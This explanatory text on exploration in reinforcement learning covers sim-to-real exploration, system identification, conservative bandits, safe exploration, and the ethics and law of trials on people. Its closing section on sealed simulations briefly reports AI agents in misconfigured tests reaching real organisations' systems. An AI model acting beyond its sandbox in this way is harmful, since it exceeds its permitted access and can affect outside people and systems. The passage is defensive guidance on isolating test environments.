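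In symbols, let *C* be a way of collecting *N* runs, *I* the learning method, and *J* the real performance of a policy. The developer looks for the *C* that maximises

*J*(*I*(*C*(*N*))).

The value of a run therefore depends on how much it improves the final policy, regardless of the reward the system earns during the run. The best behaviour for collecting data may be very different from the best behaviour for the task. In an earlier system by several of the same researchers, a robot learned additional policies for side goals, and a scheduler chose which to run according to how much their data would help with the main task. The robot learned its main policy from all the stored records, but the additional policies were not part of the solution.

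Riedmiller and colleagues also suggest using a learned model of the environment to choose actions during data collection, rather than to train the final policy. If the model is wrong, the developer may waste some trials, but the policy still learns from what really happened. This is a considerable advantage over training entirely in a simulator, where the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

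The objective in this paper does not count how well the system performs while it is collecting data. That suits a robot in a laboratory better than a lender, whose trial loans lose money and may harm borrowers. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. It also acknowledges that finding the best way to collect data may be computationally infeasible, so developers may have to use approximations.

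### Learning in simulation how to explore

Wagenmaker and colleagues use a simulator in this way and prove that doing so can greatly reduce the number of real trials. They observe that exploring a task usually demands less precision than solving it. A robot needs accurate movements to push a puck to a target, but it can learn how the puck slides from almost any contact. A simulator too inaccurate to teach the task may therefore still be good enough to teach the robot to hit the puck.

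Their theoretical example resembles a combination lock. Suppose a robot chooses between buttons A and B at each of 20 steps, and reaches the final stage only if it presses A every time. There it can discover a large reward. If it presses buttons at random, it gets there about once in a million attempts, because

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Ten more steps would multiply the number of attempts by 1,024.

Now suppose the robot's simulator is correct until the final stage but leaves out the reward there, so pressing B looks better. In *direct transfer*, the developer trains a policy in the simulator and then runs it on the real robot. Here, that policy always presses B. If the developer makes 10% of the actions random, the robot presses A with 5% probability at each step and reaches the final stage about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Starting from the simulator's best policy is therefore a far worse way to reach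 the final stage than pressing buttons at random.

The proof uses two possible real environments that differ only in what happens at the end. For a task of *H* steps, a system that learns without a simulator by ε-greedy exploration may need on the order of 2^(*H*/2) trials to tell which one it is in. Direct transfer with random actions may need on the order of 2^*H*. These results apply to simple ways of exploring. Other methods need fewer trials in theory, but they rely on computations that Wagenmaker and colleagues describe as often unavailable in practice.

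The developer can solve the problem with the same simulator by training a set of policies to reach every part of the simulated environment, instead of training a policy to earn the reward. One of them learns to press A 20 times. On the real robot, this policy reaches the final stage, where the developer observes the reward that the simulator lacked.

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. For each step *h* of the task, train a set of policies in the simulator that between them cover the situations and actions possible at that step.
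2. In each real trial, pick one of these policies at random, follow it up to its step *h*, and then act at random until the end.
3. Estimate the value of each action from the real records. Start with the last step and work backwards, adding the reward at each step to the best estimated value at the next.
4. Test the resulting policy and the simulator's own best policy in further real trials, and keep the better one.

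Because of the last step, the developer still benefits if direct transfer happens to work. Half of the real trials go to exploration, and a quarter go to testing each of the two policies.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that *d* numerical features of a situation and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what follows. Let *A* be the number of possible actions, and let λ measure how easily some simulated policy can reach the least accessible combination of features. The simulator's largest error at any one step, ε_sim, must satisfy

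ε_sim ≤ λ / (64*dHA*³).

This is the same kind of error that appears in the simulation lemma. If the condition holds, the algorithm will probably find a policy within Δ of the best possible value, provided that the number of real trials is at least

*c* × *d*²*H*¹⁶ / Δ⁸ × a logarithmic factor,

where *c* is a constant. The number of trials grows as a power of the task's length, not exponentially with it. The tolerated loss Δ can also be as small as the developer likes, without a more accurate simulator. In direct transfer, by contrast, the simulator's error limits how good the final policy can be.

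The condition is very strict. λ can be at most 1/*d*, so with two features and two actions, ε_sim must be below 1/(2,048*H*). For a 20-step task, the error must be below about 0.0024 percentage points. Under this condition, the simulation lemma shows that direct transfer would already lose less than 0.1% of the highest possible reward. The theorem therefore describes an exponentially faster way to remove a very small loss. It does not cover the case developers care about most, in which the simulator is so poor that a robot trained in it fails the task outright.

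The exponents are also impractically large. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the required trials by 65,536, and halving the tolerated loss multiplies them by 256. With two features, 20 steps and a tolerated loss of 1 out of 20, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10²¹ trials, even without its constant and logarithmic factor, which is far more than the million random attempts at the lock. For the same tolerated loss, the formula falls below 2^*H* only for tasks longer than about 110 steps. Guarantees of this kind are often much too pessimistic, and the result is more useful as evidence that the approach can scale than as a guide to how many trials a developer should plan for.

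### Why some random action is still needed

A policy that explores the whole simulator can still miss something in reality. Suppose a gentle push and a firm push have the same effect on a puck in the simulator. A set of policies could then cover everything the simulator distinguishes while only pushing gently. If firm pushes work slightly better on the real table, the developer won't learn this from running those policies. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be as large as ε_sim, however many trials the developer runs.

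Random actions fix this because, under the condition on simulator error, the exploration policies have already brought the real system close to every situation that matters. The number of steps that remain grows only with the logarithm of the quantities in the problem. With two actions to choose from, random choice has a one in 1,024 chance of getting ten particular steps right, so a developer might be able to run enough trials to succeed. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 10³⁰¹.

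### The test on a real robot

For the real-world test, the researchers replaced parts of the algorithm with methods that work with neural networks. A robot arm had to push a puck 75 millimetres wide from the centre of a surface to its edge. The researchers trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million steps in a simulator. A separate network predicted which policy was in control from the positions of the arm and puck, and each policy earned more reward when it was easier to identify. This encouraged the policies to behave differently. They also earned reward for progress on the task, which kept their behaviour relevant to the puck.

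On the real robot, the exploration policies collected data for another policy that was learning the task. The researchers compared this with direct transfer, in which a policy trained to do the task in simulation kept learning from its own real attempts. The exploration method solved the task in all six runs, and direct transfer solved it in none. Because direct transfer also included real practice, a lack of practice does not explain its failures. The exploration policies pushed the puck more successfully, which gave the learner more useful data.

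If the two methods were equally good, a split this complete in favour of exploration would happen only about one time in 900. But six runs of each method are too few to estimate precisely how often either would succeed in general. The test covered only one robot pushing one puck, and the runs seem to have used a single set of exploration policies and a single task policy from the simulator, so they show little about how much the results depend on luck in the simulated training.

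Two simulator-to-simulator tests support the same conclusion. In one, a robot with chopsticks had to touch a hanging ball and was rewarded only when it succeeded. With direct transfer, the robot never touched the ball in the altered simulator and learned nothing. The exploration policies led it to touch the ball occasionally, which was enough for the learner to master the task. In the other test, a robot had to hammer in a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the range it had trained on. Direct transfer did learn this task, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate than the exploration policies achieved.

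### Choosing trials that reveal physical settings

Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that no choice of settings would make the simulator match reality. Often, though, a simulator has roughly the right physics and only lacks the correct values for mass, friction or the strength of a motor. Estimating these values from real recordings is called *system identification*. The developer repeats the recorded actions in the simulator and looks for the settings θ that minimise

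Σ ‖simulated next state(θ) − recorded next state‖².

A close match does not prove that the settings are right. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, illustrate this with an object that responds to a push *u* and slows in proportion to its velocity *v*. In each time step it moves by

*bu* − *cv*,

where *b* is its response to the push and *c* is the drag. Suppose the true values are *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. If every recording has *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, the object always moves by 0.5. The settings *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3 would give exactly the same result, so more of these recordings cannot rule them out. But when somebody pushes the object from rest, the true movement is 1 and the simulator with the wrong settings predicts 0.8.

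The developer could separate the two settings by pushing the object from rest and then letting it coast. For more complicated systems, researchers use the *Fisher information*, a measure of how strongly a planned trial would respond to small changes in the settings. If θ has several components and *J* lists how much each would change the next state, then

*F* = (1/σ²) Σ *J*ᵀ*J*,

where σ is the size of the noise. For estimates that are right on average, the total squared error is at least the trace of *F*⁻¹, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Two recordings with *u* = 1 and *v* = 1 leave this bound infinite. With σ = 1, one push from rest and one period of coasting at *v* = 1 bring it down to 2.

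Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, used this measure to choose a single real trial. They trained an exploration policy in a simulator to minimize the trace of *F*⁻¹, averaged over a range of plausible settings because they did not know the true ones. The real robot then ran this policy once. The researchers used the recording to estimate the settings, trained a new policy in the corrected simulator, and ran it on the real robot without further practice.

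In one test, the robot handled an unevenly weighted rod to find out where the weight lay, then had to balance it on a narrow support. In the other test, it had to slide a puck into a target zone on a waxed board. The researchers compared the method with domain randomisation, which used no real trials.

| Task | Success after one exploratory trial | Success with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
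| Balancing a rod | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Sliding a puck to a target zone | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rod result is convincing for such a small test, because balancing a rod requires knowing where its weight is. The method succeeded in only one of three attempts when the weight was near the middle, where the recording left the settings ambiguous. The puck result is weaker, since a difference at least that large in the method's favour would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Neither comparison shows that the real trial had to be carefully chosen, because the alternative used no real trial. Memmel and colleagues did test this in simulation, where the success rate in hitting a ball to a target was about 11% with random exploration and 28% with their method, which is still low.

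Exploration is more dangerous with legged robots, since a policy that seeks informative movements may make the robot fall. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) kept a tested walking policy in control and varied only its commands, such as speed and gait. They first recorded ordinary movements and used them to estimate the robot's physical parameters. They then used the corrected simulator to choose a more informative sequence of commands, and refined the estimates with the new recordings. They report that policies trained with the refined simulator did 42% to 63% better than the alternatives on several movement tasks.

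Shin and colleagues argue that minimising the trace of *F*⁻¹ has a weakness. A robot can reduce it simply by moving more violently, even if the effects of different settings remain hard to tell apart. Their method also asks what share of the information about each setting no other setting could imitate. In the example with *b* and *c*, that share is

1 − (Σ*uv*)² / (Σ*u*² × Σ*v*²).

It is 0 when the push and the velocity are always equal, and 1 when pushing and coasting alternate. The method divides a ten-second trial into five parts and is meant to make every setting stand out in at least one.

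The researchers tested the method on a real humanoid robot by estimating 60 settings and predicting held-out movements. They also used a simulated four-legged robot with known settings, which let them measure how often the robot fell over when controlled by a policy trained on the estimates. The table includes the trace method that Sobanbabu and colleagues used.

| Data used to correct the simulator | Reduction in prediction error, real humanoid | Falls, simulated four-legged robot |
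|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% |
| Ordinary commands | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| Commands chosen by the trace method | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Commands chosen by Shin and colleagues | 14.4% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement came from having any recordings of the target robot. Choosing the commands carefully helped further in the simulated test, but on the real humanoid, ordinary commands did slightly better than the trace method. A trial that looks more informative in a simulator is therefore not always more useful on the real robot. Shin and colleagues also acknowledge that their more accurate predictions have so far brought only limited improvements in controlling the real humanoid, and suggest that its onboard sensors may not provide enough information about the settings.

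An engineer can sometimes design suitable trials without an algorithm. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) describes a surface vessel that performed four manoeuvres, each used to estimate different simulator settings. The forward run was used to estimate the drag on forward motion, the reverse run the strength of reverse thrust, the turn the resistance to turning, and the zigzag the drag on sideways motion. The developers fixed each group of settings before estimating the next, which kept errors in one from hiding errors in another. They also kept each value within 30% of a first estimate based on physics. This limit rules out absurd values, but it would also rule out the correct value if the first estimate were too far off.

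### Choosing which simulated settings to practise

When a simulator has adjustable settings, the developer must decide which ones the policy should practise on. Domain randomisation may spend much of the training time on settings the policy has already mastered. In *environment design*, a teacher program proposes settings, and the policy, called the student, learns to handle them. As the student improves, the teacher proposes harder ones.

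The teacher needs a way to recognise a useful setting. A low score is a poor guide, because some settings are impossible. Researchers often use *regret*, which is

best achievable score − student's present score.

Suppose a driving simulator has three settings, with invented scores:

| Setting | Best achievable score | Student's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 85 | 50 | 35 |
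| Sheet ice | 10 | 8 | 2 |

A teacher that maximises regret chooses heavy rain, whereas one that looked for low scores would choose sheet ice, where even a perfect driver could hardly do better than the student. In theory, if teacher and student reach a point where neither can gain by changing its behaviour, the student's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret across all the settings. In practice, the best achievable score is usually unknown, so the developer has to estimate it, perhaps from the best result any policy has achieved so far.

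Jiang and colleagues add that a student must be able to learn from the chosen setting in a reasonable time. Some settings have high regret because the solution is far beyond the student's present abilities. Solutions should also be consistent across settings. If a red light meant "stop" in one simulated town and "go" in another that looked the same, practice in the first would make the student worse in the second.

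Even a good teacher can choose only from the settings that the simulator's builders provided, so the student's progress will eventually level off. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose searching for entirely new environments, each written as a program, and scoring them by

learning potential + difference from environments already found − distance from real tasks.

The last term matters because a search over arbitrary programs would mostly find programs that do not run or are unrelated to the task. The formula does not specify what real tasks look like, so people have to supply examples and keep them up to date.

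For the shopping assistant, the developers would collect conversations that had gone badly and websites where the assistant often got lost. A person could take over when the assistant was very uncertain, which would also show the assistant what to do next. The developers would then add the new kinds of page to the simulator, either by programming them or by retraining a world model, and generate many variations for the assistant to practise on. Its performance in the simulator would suggest where to collect real data next. Jiang and colleagues propose this design but do not build it. Misleading proxies would also be a problem here if the developers judged conversations by whether users clicked on something.

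### Which working loops explore

A system can be retrained often without exploring what it has never observed. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2022 that many large systems, including video recommendation and traffic prediction, collected new data with little regard to what the model could learn from it. In more recent systems, data collection varies in how deliberately it targets gaps. All the measurements in the table come from the systems' own developers.

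| System | Source of new real data | Deliberate exploration? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobanbabu and colleagues' legged robots, 2025 | Commands chosen to reveal physical settings | Yes | 42% to 63% better on movement tasks |
| Shin and colleagues' humanoid, 2026 | Commands chosen to tell settings apart | Yes | 14.4% lower prediction error, little gain in control |
| Google's filter for new videos, 2025 | Showings to users who might plausibly like the video | Yes | 10% more videos available to the main system |
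| Online marketplace's phone notifications, 2026 | Random choice of message in 10% of decisions | Yes | No measurable business gain |
| Motional's driving data | Recordings selected from ordinary driving | Only in choosing what to keep | No measured improvement in its article |

The robot loops come closest to the full cycle, because a simulator helps choose the trials and the results correct the simulator. These loops are still research projects in which people start each round. The video and notification systems explore with real users but have no simulator to correct. Motional's engineers search for rare recordings, but their selection does not change where or how the cars drive.

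All of these systems gather data in stages, and a neural network that trains only on the new data can lose abilities it had before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a driving model might drive worse in rain after a month of training on snow. Riedmiller and colleagues recommend keeping all past experience in the shared memory and reusing it in later training. DAgger does much the same by training each new model on every answer the expert has given so far.

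The developer must also choose the mixture of old and new records to train on. If the memory holds 100,000 old records and 1,000 new ones, sampling all records with equal probability would pick a new one only about 1% of the time, and the model would learn slowly from the latest trials. Drawing half of each training batch from the new records would correct this while still training on the old ones. But each new record would then be used 100 times as often as each old one, so a few unusual trials could have too much influence.

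Old records remain useful as long as the world still works the same way. A recording of how a robot's leg responded to a motor stays valid when the developer changes the walking policy, because the policy does not alter the leg. But the leg may wear, and on the waxed board each shot moves some of the wax, so friction measured a few shots earlier may already be out of date. The lender's loans from before the new employer arrived may be out of date too, but dropping them would make the estimate of group B's repayment rate less precise.

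## Limiting the harm and cost of exploration

Real trials can cause harm that later data can't undo. A simulated robot that falls down the stairs can be reset, but a real one may break or hurt somebody. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan may struggle to borrow for years, even if the lender learns from the default.

Ordinary exploration rules do not prevent harmful actions. If a robot makes ten decisions a second among 20 actions, and an ε-greedy rule picks at random 5% of the time, these random picks alone will make it take each action about once every 40 seconds, including any that would drive it off a ledge. A UCB rule is no safer, because its uncertainty bonus is largest for actions that have never been tried.

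### When an action should stay untried

A trial is valuable because its result improves later decisions, so one that could destroy the only robot or kill a patient is rarely worth running. Small risks also add up. If each trial has a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage, a hundred trials have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

Some outcomes arrive too late for anyone to stop a trial early. In its 5% trial, the lender makes 15 loans a month to group B. If it learned each outcome within a month, it could stop after two months and 30 loans. At a repayment rate of 60%, about 12 of those loans would default. If each loan takes a year to run its course, the lender will have made 180 loans before it learns how the first ones ended, and about 72 of the 180 will default.

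The people harmed by exploration may also gain nothing from what the lender learns. If group B does repay only 60% of the time, the lender uses that knowledge to keep refusing the group. This saves the lender money, but the 72 borrowers still have debts they cannot pay.

### A budget for losses

A company can at least limit its own losses. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a manager who wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. Their algorithm compares the company's earnings with what its usual action, the baseline, would have earned. After *t* decisions, the budget is

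total earned − (1 − α) × *t* × μ₀,

where μ₀ is the baseline's average payoff and α is the fraction the company is willing to give up. Each use of the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget. The algorithm explores only if the budget would stay at or above zero on a cautious estimate of the new action's payoff. Otherwise it uses the baseline until the budget has recovered.

The lender can apply a similar rule every month. Group A earns it 35,000 a month, so with α = 10% each month adds 3,500 to the budget. A trial loan can lose at most 400, so the lender divides its budget by 400 to find how many trial loans it can make. The table uses invented repayments and assumes that the lender knows each month's outcomes by the end of that month.

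| Month | Budget available | Trial loans | Repaid | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 8 | 6 | −200 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 17 | 10 | −1,800 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8,500 | 21 | 13 | −1,900 | 6,600 |

After three months, the lender has lost 3,900 on 46 trial loans, less than 4% of what group A brought in. The upper end of a 95% interval for group B's repayment rate is now below 80%, so a UCB lender would stop lending to group B. Without the budget, it would have approved all 300 applicants in the first month, at an expected loss of 30,000. If outcomes took a year to arrive, the lender would have to count every open loan as a loss of 400 and could make only eight or nine trial loans a month.

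Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their version of UCB keeps expected earnings above the limit at every step. The limit slows learning, and the earnings forgone as a result grow roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the permitted loss, so halving α roughly doubles them. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that average payoffs stay constant and that the company knows what the baseline earns or can estimate it.

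*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to decisions that depend on the individual case, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it to tasks with many steps. According to the second paper, a guarantee about expected performance still allows poor results in practice, depending on where the system starts and what happens to it.

The budget also counts only the lender's money, not the harm to the 17 borrowers who default in the table. Any unspent budget keeps growing, so after a year without trials the lender would have 42,000 to spend and could make 105 risky loans at once. The rule suits losses that a company can spread over time, but not harms such as a car crash, which a good record does not make acceptable.

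### Keeping a way back

For physical systems, a developer can restrict exploration to actions from which the system can recover. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) lets a robot explore a location only if it can get there and back safely. This rules out, for example, a ramp that the robot can descend but not climb. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) requires the return to be safe even when actions have partly random effects, as when wheels slip.

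Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a trusted policy as the way back. This is a cautious policy that performs poorly but stays within a safety limit, such as a maximum amount of collision damage. Their method, SOOPER, checks each new action before taking it. Leaving aside a discount on later costs, the system takes the action only if

cost so far + cautious estimate of future cost < safety limit.

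The estimate assumes that the system takes the new action and then hands control to the trusted policy. It includes a penalty for uncertainty about what would follow. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 3, the predicted future cost is 2 and the uncertainty penalty is 6. The total is 11, so the trusted policy takes over. When additional data reduce the penalty to 4, the total falls to 9 and the system can try the action.

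Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every round of learning. They assume that the trusted policy is safe, that the true environment lies within the model's stated range of uncertainty, and that there are known limits on how complicated the environment's behaviour is and how abruptly it changes.

A test of the method used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in its controls and position measurements. Its trusted policy came from a physics simulator, and the car then learned from real drives. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the trusted policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

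The cost measured the energy lost in collisions, plus a penalty for leaving the test area, so the limit allowed some contact with the tyres. The published results are averages, so individual drives could have exceeded the limit. Still, the car doubled its performance while learning on real hardware.

In a similar experiment, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained several models of a race car's behaviour and required each new policy to be safe according to all of them. In three runs on a real car, this method improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the models' average prediction had higher collision costs during training. This supports taking uncertainty into account, although three runs is a small sample.

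### Expanding from what is known to be safe

*SafeOpt*, an algorithm published in 2015, starts from a few options that the developer knows to be safe and gradually adds neighbouring ones. In the earlier lending example, borrowers at the minimum credit score of 660 repaid 85% of the time, and the lender assumed that this rate changes by at most half a percentage point per point of score. On that assumption, borrowers with scores of 650 or more repay at least 80% of the time, which is the break-even rate. If loans at 650 show a repayment rate of at least 84%, the lender can lower the minimum to 642 by the same reasoning.

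In general, SafeOpt treats an untried option *a*′ as safe if some tested option *a* satisfies

lower estimate for *a* − *L* × distance between *a* and *a*′ ≥ safety threshold,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the outcome can change. Among the options it considers safe, the algorithm looks for those that might be the best or might allow the safe set to grow, and tries the most uncertain of them. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to robots, proves that the safe set must grow within a finite number of trials unless no further growth is possible.

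The method cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one beyond it. Suppose borrowers with scores between 600 and 630 repay 75% of the time, but those at 560 repay 90% of the time, perhaps because many are recent immigrants with short credit histories. The lender stops above 630 and never discovers the borrowers at 560. Vignola and colleagues' proof has the same limit, since it guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal only among those the system can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

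### Why the log cannot show that a new action is safe

All these calculations depend on knowledge of cases that nobody has tried. If the repayment rate actually changes by one percentage point for each point of score, borrowers at 650 may repay only 75% of the time, and the lender has approved an unsafe step. If the lender cautiously assumes six percentage points per point of score, the rate at 659 could be as low as 79%, so it never lends below 660. To choose the right figure, the lender would need to know how repayment changes below 660, which is what the trial was meant to find out.

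The two-worlds argument applies here too, because the same action can be harmless in one world and disastrous in the other. For this reason, Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that SafeOpt's uncertainty estimates require an upper bound on the norm, a number that measures how complicated the unknown function is. They argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they usually know about a machine. They also found that most implementations replace the theoretically justified width of the uncertainty range with a fixed value, often two standard deviations, which removes the guarantee. In their simulations, both guessing the bound and fixing the width led to errors that could make unsafe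 settings look safe. But *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a very cautious bound can stop exploration altogether.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on *L* and a limit on measurement error. Engineers can sometimes get these from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm from data. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements and calculate the norm of each. Their guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as these norms. This may be more reasonable than guessing a number, but it is still an assumption about unobserved behaviour.

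SOOPER's trusted policy raises the same difficulty. If the policy comes from a simulator, the developer needs an upper bound on the sim-to-real gap, and that bound has to come from outside the log.

### Human approval and staged release

A developer can require a person to approve any risky action. This works only if the system can identify which actions are risky, and a score that misses unfamiliar wines may also miss unfamiliar dangers. The reviewer also needs time. A loan application can wait for review, but the race car makes 3,600 decisions a minute and would hit a tyre before a person could review one. The reviewer must also have information that the system lacks. A loan officer whose only experience of group B is the same five loans would probably refuse the same people.

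With *staged release*, a company that has finished silent testing gives a new version 1% of cases, then perhaps 10%, and then all of them. If results get worse, it returns to the old version (a *rollback*). This limits how many people a fault can affect if the fault appears before the next stage begins, but a rare fault may not appear by then. If the first 1,000 trips pass without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and the next 100,000 trips could bring about 300 accidents. A rollback also requires that the old version still works. It can restore the software within minutes but can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a crash or a loan default.

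### Trials on people

An applicant who accepts a trial loan has not necessarily agreed to take part in an experiment. To get informed consent, the lender would have to tell her that its model predicts a 40% default rate for people like her. Some applicants would then decline, and those who went ahead might be less likely to default than those who declined. The lender could reduce applicants' risk by making trial loans smaller or forgiving those that default. But people may repay small or forgivable loans at a different rate from ordinary ones, so the lender may learn less about how ordinary loans would perform.

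Exploration can also treat applicants unequally. The 5% trial approves 15 applicants a month from group B and refuses 285 others with identical files. Choosing by lottery gives them all the same chance, which is arguably fairer than a loan officer's arbitrary choice, but the lottery applies only to group B. If the groups differed by race or sex, it would usually be illegal in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on these and several other grounds, and requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons on request.

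Other credit rules limit trial loans more directly. American mortgage lenders must generally make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can repay. The European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit permits a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet its terms. A lender that expects to lose money on its trial loans would have trouble satisfying either rule, even if it makes them to find out whether it has been unfair.

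An ethics committee must usually approve a medical trial, and patients must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research. Many trials also have an independent board that can stop them early. Doctors generally consider random assignment acceptable only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The lender thinks there is a 29% chance that group B is a good risk, which is perhaps enough doubt to meet that standard.

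Online platforms have much more freedom, and routinely run A/B tests without asking each user. In 2014, Facebook researchers were widely criticized after reporting that they had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds for a week. They had treated users' acceptance of the site's general terms as consent. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks to the public before they introduce features likely to affect those risks. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is stricter about high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Developers who test such a system on people in real conditions before putting it on the market generally need those people's informed consent, and must be able to reverse the system's decisions.

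### The harm of never trying

Refusing to explore also harms people. If group B would repay 85% of the time, the lender turns away about 255 good borrowers every month. None of them agreed to this policy either, and they can't prove that they would have repaid. The harm is likely to fall on the same group each time, as it did on Black and Hispanic applicants in the hiring study when the model retrained without exploring.

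The lender can roughly compare the two harms. Suppose it runs the trial for a year and then, if the group turns out to be a good risk, lends to all the group's applicants for another year. If the odds are 2.5 to 1 against the group being a good risk, this plan would produce on average about 1,000 repaid loans and 210 defaults. By this measure, the trial does more good than harm unless a default hurts a borrower nearly five times as much as a repaid loan helps one.

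That may well be true when a default costs somebody their home but not when the lender writes off a small loan. The calculation also adds together different people's gains and losses, which a borrower in default could reasonably reject. It does show that leaving a group unexplored is not a neutral choice, and that a lender can improve the balance by making defaults on trial loans less damaging.

### Exploring in a sealed simulation

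SOOPER uses its learned model to practise actions that its safety check would not allow on the real car. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that limits safety violations with high probability if the initial policy is safe. If that policy is unsafe, violations fall towards the same limit during training. Policies trained this way in simulation controlled a real humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. These results are encouraging, but because of the sim-to-real gap, a guarantee for simulated training does not automatically apply to a real robot.

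The simulation must also be sealed, so that nothing the system does inside it can affect real people, accounts or machines. If a developer lets a customer-service agent practise on a copy of a shop's database that is still connected to the shop's email system, every simulated cancellation sends a real customer a message. The developer should remove working passwords and payment details, replace customers' personal data with invented records, and block outside connections. Checking the blocks before the test matters as much as setting them up. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that AI agents in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations' systems.

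A leak is especially dangerous during exploration because the developer may have removed the approval steps and spending limits that would restrain the agent on a live system. Keeping these safeguards wherever the test allows provides a second barrier.

Sealing limits agents that will work on the open web to practising on stored copies of websites, which go out of date. A developer can refresh the copies with a separate program that only reads public pages. The agent will still need some trials on live sites, which the developer can begin with an account that can browse and fill a basket but cannot pay.
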